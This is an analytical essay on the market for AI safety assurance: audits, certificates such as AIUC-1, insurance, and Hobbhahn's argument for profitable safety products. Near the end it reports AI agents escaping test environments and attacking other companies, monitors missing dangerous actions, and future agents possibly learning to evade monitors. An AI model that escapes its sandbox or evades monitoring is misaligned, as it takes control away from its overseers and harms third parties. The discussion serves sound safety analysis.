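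Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A developer that signed could therefore keep the promise with a brief test or decide that no test was appropriate.

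Large customers could create a requirement sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments demand audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and decide which AI risks insurance must cover. An insurer that might have to pay for an AI company's mistakes would have a reason to ask for a good audit. Brundage and colleagues also want an official body to check the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

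Any such rule would have to specify testers' access as well as the test. If a law required only "independent testing before release", developers could go back to giving testers only a nearly finished model, and the Hugging Face attack would still have gone unnoticed. A more useful rule would name the records and staff testers can have access to, let testers report on models in internal use, and forbid removing failure rates from the published version.

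## Telling demand for results from compliance signalling

A law requiring outside tests of frontier models would increase sales of those tests, but it wouldn't show whether developers wanted the results. No published figures break down spending on AI safety tools by the buyer's motive, so outsiders have to infer motives from what customers do. Present evidence suggests that companies buy guardrails, fraud detectors and tests of their own products mainly for the results, and certificates mainly to show others.

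### Six questions about a purchase

1. Does spending change when a legal deadline moves? If Northmere Bank, the invented bank, cancels a test because legislators delay a law, the law was probably the reason for the purchase. A bank that wanted to find faults would carry on, though it might do more urgent work first.

2. Would the customer buy if nobody else saw the result? A vendor could find out by offering the same test at two prices, such as £30,000 with a report that the bank may show to clients and £24,000 with a confidential one. A bank that would refuse the confidential version even at £5,000 has little use for the findings.

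3. Has a finding changed or stopped a release? Compare planned launch dates with actual ones, and list what engineers changed after each report. Twelve reports and no delays could mean that the bank ignores bad news or that its chatbots are very good, so read the reports too.

4. Does the buyer choose the strictest supplier or the quickest? A bank that asks suppliers which faults they found for earlier clients probably wants faults found. One that asks only for a price and a delivery date may just want the document.

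5. Does the customer use the tool after the sale? Count the alerts that led to a decision, or the tests that staff ran last month. Hours of use can mislead. Blake (2026), in *Disseqt AI Raises $8M for Enterprise AI Agent Control*, reports that a customer of the software company LogicGate cut the time it spends on assessments by 75%, or about 1,200 hours a year. That is a real saving, but it measures how fast staff complete assessments and not how many problems they find.

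6. Does someone who would bear the loss rely on it? A fraud department that keeps a detector after a year of paying for missed fraud probably finds it useful. An insurer that lowers a premium because of a test is risking its own money on the result.

The first question identifies purchases that were mandatory, but these can still lead to real improvements. If a law forces Northmere to test its chatbot and the bank then fixes the faults, the purchase fails the first question but does well on the third.

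### A grade for each product group

The grades below are judgements about the typical purchase, since nobody has measured buyers' motives directly.

| Product group | Likely main motive | Reason for the grade | Strongest counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and agent monitors | Results | They run every day, and staff have to deal with what they block | A customer can leave one in a mode that only logs, and still tell clients it has one |
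| Detectors | Results at banks and streaming services, mixed elsewhere | The buyer loses money when fraud gets through | Platforms dropped Logically when their policies changed |
| Evaluation tools | Results for private tests, signalling for published scores | Engineers rerun private tests after each change | Developers also pay for private analyses of their public rankings |
| Interpretability | Results, though not always safety | The findings go to people who can change the model | Most public examples come from the seller |
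| Outside tests of frontier models | Mixed | Developers get useful findings but control access | METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Governance platforms | Mandated demand, with some signalling | Vendors use legal deadlines to sell them | Investors kept funding vendors after the EU's delay |
| Audits and certificates | Signalling | Clients ask for the document, and many don't read it | Security agencies check systems whose results they can't publish |

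Independent assurers say customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, according to Pratt in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* This seems to conflict with the grade for guardrails and monitors. Companies may be buying monitoring from security vendors instead, which would fit Gartner's estimates of spending. But some companies probably stop checking once they have approval to launch, and a company that has changed its model three times since its last test shows little interest in the result.

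The strongest counter-evidence on audits comes from British defence, security and police organisations. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. One intelligence organisation in the study checks its AI systems mostly in-house and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tests. Its work is secret, so it can't be doing this to impress customers.

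That organisation also adds very little to vendors' sales. If other buyers who care most about results do the work themselves, spending on outside products will understate the demand for results. But a shortage of skills limits how many buyers can do this. Several interviewees in defence called outside suppliers "critical" because their own organisations lacked the people to do the checks.

Outside tests of frontier models are the hardest to grade. Goodfire's work at OpenAI does well on the second question because its findings go mainly to researchers who can use them. Apollo's assessment will end in public reports, which OpenAI could use to reassure governments and customers, though it may also be interested in the findings. A better sign would be a record of what OpenAI changed after each assessment, including any release it delayed.

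### What the EU's delay could reveal

The EU's decision in June 2026 to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties is close to a natural experiment because it changed the deadline for some companies but not others. If customers were buying governance platforms mainly to meet the deadline, sales to affected companies should have fallen after the delay compared with sales to everyone else.

Distinguishing demand for results from compliance signalling would require monthly revenue data from several vendors, with new contracts and renewals shown separately, and a record of which customers have high-risk systems in the EU. Customers' staffing is a useful second measure. A customer that cancels its software but keeps its AI risk staff may have decided that the staff were more useful, while one that cuts both has probably lost interest in managing AI risk.

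Suppose vendors pooled their renewal figures and found the following invented results.

| Customers | Renewed, second half of 2025 | Renewed, second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected by the delay | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Not affected | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

The renewal rate fell by ten percentage points among affected customers and by two among the others, so the delay might explain eight points of the drop. With only 100 customers in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Vendors would need about 550 customers in each group and period to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large.

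The figures for this comparison should start well before November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the delay, because some customers may have held off buying months before legislators adopted it. Many of the effects may also come late, because a customer that signed a one-year contract in May 2026 won't decide whether to renew until May 2027.

No vendor seems to have published such figures. The nearest public evidence is Blake's report that AI governance companies raised about $409.7 million in 15 deals between 2 September and 10 November 2026. That is between Gartner's two estimates of customer spending on AI governance for the whole year, $275 million and $492 million. The delay clearly didn't deter investors. But they are betting on future sales and may expect customers to return as the new deadline approaches, so the funding doesn't show that customers want the results.

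### Surveys of buyers' reasons

There seems to be no public survey from 2025 or 2026 of why a representative group of customers bought AI safety tools. The available studies mostly cover sellers, experts or small groups of buyers, and several of the organisations behind them want the market to grow.

Sellers told the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that reputation was the main reason customers sought assurance. They also noticed that laws such as the EU AI Act were becoming more important. Sellers hear customers' reasons directly, but a customer concerned about its reputation could want either results or a signal of compliance.

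Karner and colleagues got more specific answers. Some interviewees had good reasons to want results: they wanted AI that gave them an operational advantage, feared errors that could cost lives or lead to miscarriages of justice, and wanted to check suppliers' claims. Others mentioned policy requirements or wanted to show that they had followed due process, and the study found that some people see assurance as "box-ticking". Imperial College London's Centre for Sectoral Economic Performance, which looks for ways to make British industries grow, supported the study.

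At a workshop in Glasgow, the non-profit Partnership on AI and Britain's National Physical Laboratory asked attendees how to increase demand for assurance. According to Pratt, who works for the Partnership, 46% of 76 respondents considered legislation among the most promising options, and 41% chose greater transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Many attendees work in assurance and would benefit from a law requiring it, but their answers still suggest they don't expect customers' wish for results to create enough demand.

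The largest survey is about insurance. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, surveyed 600 people who make corporate insurance decisions in six countries and found high demand for AI cover (Carrier Management, 2025). But a company that wants insurance is worried about paying for a failure, and may not be willing to pay to prevent one.

A better survey would ask about behaviour, because most buyers will say they care about safety. It could ask what the company changed after its last report, who read the report and whether the company would still have paid for it if it hadn't been allowed to share it. An organisation that doesn't sell these tools or campaign for the market should pay for the survey.

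### When a certificate carries information

Signalling theory explains how a buyer can learn something from a document that the seller paid for. The economist Michael Spence set it out in 1973, using education as the example. A degree can help employers identify able workers, even if those workers learned nothing useful at university, as long as degrees are harder for less able people to get.

The same reasoning applies to AI certificates. Suppose a certificate brings a vendor £100,000 in extra profit. A vendor with a safe agent can pass the audit for £30,000, but one with an unsafe agent would have to spend £150,000 on repairs and repeated tests. Only the first vendor will apply in the short term, so the certificate gives customers some evidence that its agent is safe. But if the auditor reads only policy documents, both vendors can pass for £30,000. Both will then buy the certificate, and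 it won't help customers tell which agent is safer.

Most certificates fall between these cases. Suppose 60 of 100 vendors have safe agents, and 57 of those pass the audit. If 36 of the 40 unsafe ones also pass, 61% of certified vendors are safe, barely more than the 60% expected from choosing at random. If only four unsafe ones pass, the share is 93%. Customers therefore need to know how many unsafe agents the auditor rejects, which auditors rarely publish.

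A certificate can be expensive to get and still not show that a product is safe. If it requires 400 pages of documents, it may exclude small companies with safe products while large companies with unsafe ones pay someone to write the pages. If the allegations against Delve are true, that case is even worse, because the supplier provided the evidence as part of the package.

Buying for show can still do some good. To get an ISO 42001 certificate for one important client, Northmere has to list its AI systems, assign responsibilities and keep records. When its chatbot starts promising refunds the bank doesn't give, staff can see which version caused the problem and who can switch it off. The bank may also have hired an AI risk manager to prepare for the audit, who might notice faults outside the audit's scope.

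Karner and colleagues give some evidence that documents help in practice. GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, made a free program called Bailo that stores a description of each AI model and takes it through technical and policy reviews. One official said keeping this information was "incredibly helpful" in a highly regulated environment. The Ministry of Defence's written policy on dependable AI has also helped people there discuss what to check, although interviewees wanted more detail.

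A certificate's benefit depends on what it replaces. If Northmere spends £40,000 on a certificate and cancels a £40,000 test of its chatbot, its customers are probably worse off. A certificate can also make people careless. Karner and colleagues warn that some officials may assume someone has already checked every system the government buys.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer's money

An insurer that covers AI failures has a better reason than most to check whether a certificate means anything. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup developing a certificate with the AICPA, built its business on this idea. It launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025 and has since raised $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

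As the Cloud Security Alliance describes the process, AIUC's staff first help a vendor fix gaps in its policies and technology. They then attack the agent in realistic ways to see whether it invents answers, leaks data or misuses its tools. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* covers one part of this audit, the review of a company's policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

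AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of the audit firm Schellman argue in the podcast episode *AIUC-1* that an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or it doesn't. This makes the certificate a more informative signal, because it is harder for a poor system to get. The argument is good as far as the attacks are concerned, and the testing is a clear advantage over ISO 42001, which doesn't require any test of an agent's behaviour.

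However, the vendor has a lot of control over what AIUC tests. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and that the vendor chooses the agent, its tools and the auditor. A certificate for a vendor's customer-service agent is little use to a bank that buys the same vendor's payments agent. The vendor can also meet some requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone.

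AIUC also has several conflicts of interest, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, whose payments from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed.

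It is unclear how much they would lose. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that AIUC reportedly isn't a licensed insurer and arranges policies on behalf of one, with Beazley named as a partner. Companies in this position usually earn a commission, so the insurer would bear most of the cost of a claim. AIUC would still suffer if heavy losses made the insurer end the partnership. A buyer can learn more by asking whether the premium depends on an agent's test results. If every certified agent pays the same rate, the insurer probably isn't relying on the scores.

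Customers may want the AIUC-1 certificate both for its results and to signal compliance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, got the certificate along with insurance. Its co-founder said the certification gave the company's partners the security framework and cover they needed, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. That is mainly a sales argument, but insurance can also pay for some of the harm if an agent fails.

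### Why insurance isn't a ready-made lever

Insurers could create demand for results by offering lower premiums to customers with safer systems. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of commercial property, where higher premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements. It also notes that cyber insurers may charge more, or refuse cover, if a company has poor security.

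This works only if AI cover exists, and accounts of the market differ. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most insurers are clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks, such as false statements or poor performance. But *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Klaimee, a startup that sells cover to companies that such exclusions would affect, says in its Y Combinator listing that Berkshire, Chubb and Travelers are winning approval to exclude AI liability from standard commercial policies.

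These accounts may describe different policies. Claims Journal writes about cyber insurance, which mainly covers attacks and system failures, while Klaimee is referring to general business liability. Northmere could be covered if a hacker takes over its chatbot but not if the chatbot gives a customer costly advice. A loss caused by an agent using access the bank gave it is harder to classify, because no intruder was involved. The bank should ask its insurer about each case in writing.

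Insurers also have too few claims to know which tools reduce losses. Suppose 2% of insured companies make an AI claim each year, and a certain test cuts that to 1.4%. An insurer would need a year of data on about 7,300 companies with the test and 7,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without that data, any discount for using the test is mostly a guess. AI systems change so quickly that the data might be out of date by the time the insurer had enough.

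Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for increasing assurance. Insurers need many of the same things that assurers need, so each market's development partly depends on the other's. The report still expects insurance to increase demand eventually, though mainly for risks that involve legal liability. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* discloses that an Armilla manager took part in a workshop that informed the Partnership on AI report. Armilla sells AI insurance, so it had no obvious reason to want the report to play down insurance's potential.

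Cover can also appeal most to the companies most likely to have failures, a problem called adverse selection that the Geneva Association warned insurers about. If an insurer charges everyone £50,000 because it can't tell good systems from bad ones, companies with safe systems may decide the price is too high. The insurer is then left with the riskier companies and has to charge more. A test that identifies bad systems would help to prevent this, so insurers have a reason to pay for good tests.

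AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when they assess risk. Developers would have less power to choose a lenient auditor, although they might still look for a lenient insurer. Having money at stake doesn't guarantee a good assessment. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that before 2008 insurers covered financial products they couldn't properly assess, and suffered heavy losses.

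### Hobbhahn's case for profitable safety products

Insurance and certificates mostly concern ordinary business losses. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some profitable products could also reduce extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI, Hobbhahn means systems that can do AI safety research by themselves, including projects that would take an expert at least six months. The argument has four premises.

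The most important assumption is that what customers pay for also makes future systems safer. This requires lessons to transfer over time, which Hobbhahn thinks likely because AGI will probably come from a version of today's methods. Lessons also have to transfer between problems, so that a monitor good at catching data leaks, for example, can be adapted to catch an agent working against its owner.

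The second premise is that demand will be large. As AI does more of the economy's work, the people overseeing it will need tools, and these could take a share of AI spending similar to the 5–10% of IT spending that goes to security. By Gartner's estimates, spending on securing AI is about 0.1% of AI spending in 2026, so the share would have to grow roughly fiftyfold to reach 5%. Hobbhahn accepts that it could stay much lower if making AI safe turns out to be easy.

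The third argument is that automated safety research will need a lot of computing power, perhaps $10 million to $100 million worth in 2026 or 2027, and that investors can provide that much money faster than donors. This is plausible, but it shows only that a company could afford the research. Its investors may prefer to spend the money on sales.

Finally, Hobbhahn argues that companies interested only in profit won't solve the problem in time. Few people understand extreme risks well, and somebody has to prepare for a catastrophe before customers have experienced one. The large security companies now buying guardrail startups will probably supply protection against ordinary failures. Their entry into the market supports Hobbhahn's argument only if they neglect rarer, more serious failures.

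Hobbhahn calls the first premise "load-bearing", and recent events give it some support. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies without direct human instruction. Ordinary businesses would pay to prevent such incidents, and the incidents resemble the loss of control that worries safety researchers.

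Other evidence suggests that a monitor's record on one kind of work is a poor guide to its performance on another, even among tasks that agents do today. Claude Code's auto mode caught most of the dangerous requests in Anthropic's experiment, but it missed most of the actions it should have stopped in the test that BestHub describes. The tests used different models and instructions, so we can't tell exactly how much performance fell. Future agents may also learn to avoid monitors, which today's customers might never notice.

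Each time a much stronger model comes out, a company could test whether its earlier work on monitoring still helps. One team would spend two weeks adapting an existing monitor to the new model, while another spent two weeks building one from scratch. The earlier work was useful if the adapted monitor caught, say, 85 of 100 planted failures and the new one caught 60, but not if both caught 60. Researchers can plant only failures they have thought of, so the test would give little evidence of how well either monitor would catch a model that hides its behaviour in new ways. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most promising product, but admits that this "has not yet been verified in practice".

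One reader of the post raised a different objection, that good monitors make AI more reliable and so may also make it more profitable and speed up its development. The reader suggested asking whether the capabilities team at a company that cared about safety only for profit could have built the same product. The reply on Apollo's behalf was that monitors probably do make AI more useful to businesses but are unlikely to advance the most capable models, so the benefits outweigh the risk. That is reasonable for a monitor that checks commands, but it would be less convincing if Apollo sold the monitor's data to developers for training.

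Hobbhahn worries about this kind of drift, which could have causes other than better-paid work for AI developers. Monitors can also measure what models can do, and ordinary businesses may want features unrelated to extreme risks. Mercor's revenue shows how much developers will pay for training data and tests, but not that any particular safety company has changed direction.

Suppose a company has 30 researchers, 20 of whom work on safety. Two years later it has 90, with 30 on safety and 60 building training environments for AI developers. Safety work has grown by half, but its share has fallen from two-thirds to one-third, and the other 60 may be helping to create more dangerous models. Managers could argue that the new business pays for the safety research, and they might be right. Hobbhahn warns that such arguments are almost always available and that it is hard to tell when they are true.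 The company could make this easier to judge by deciding in advance which contracts it will refuse.
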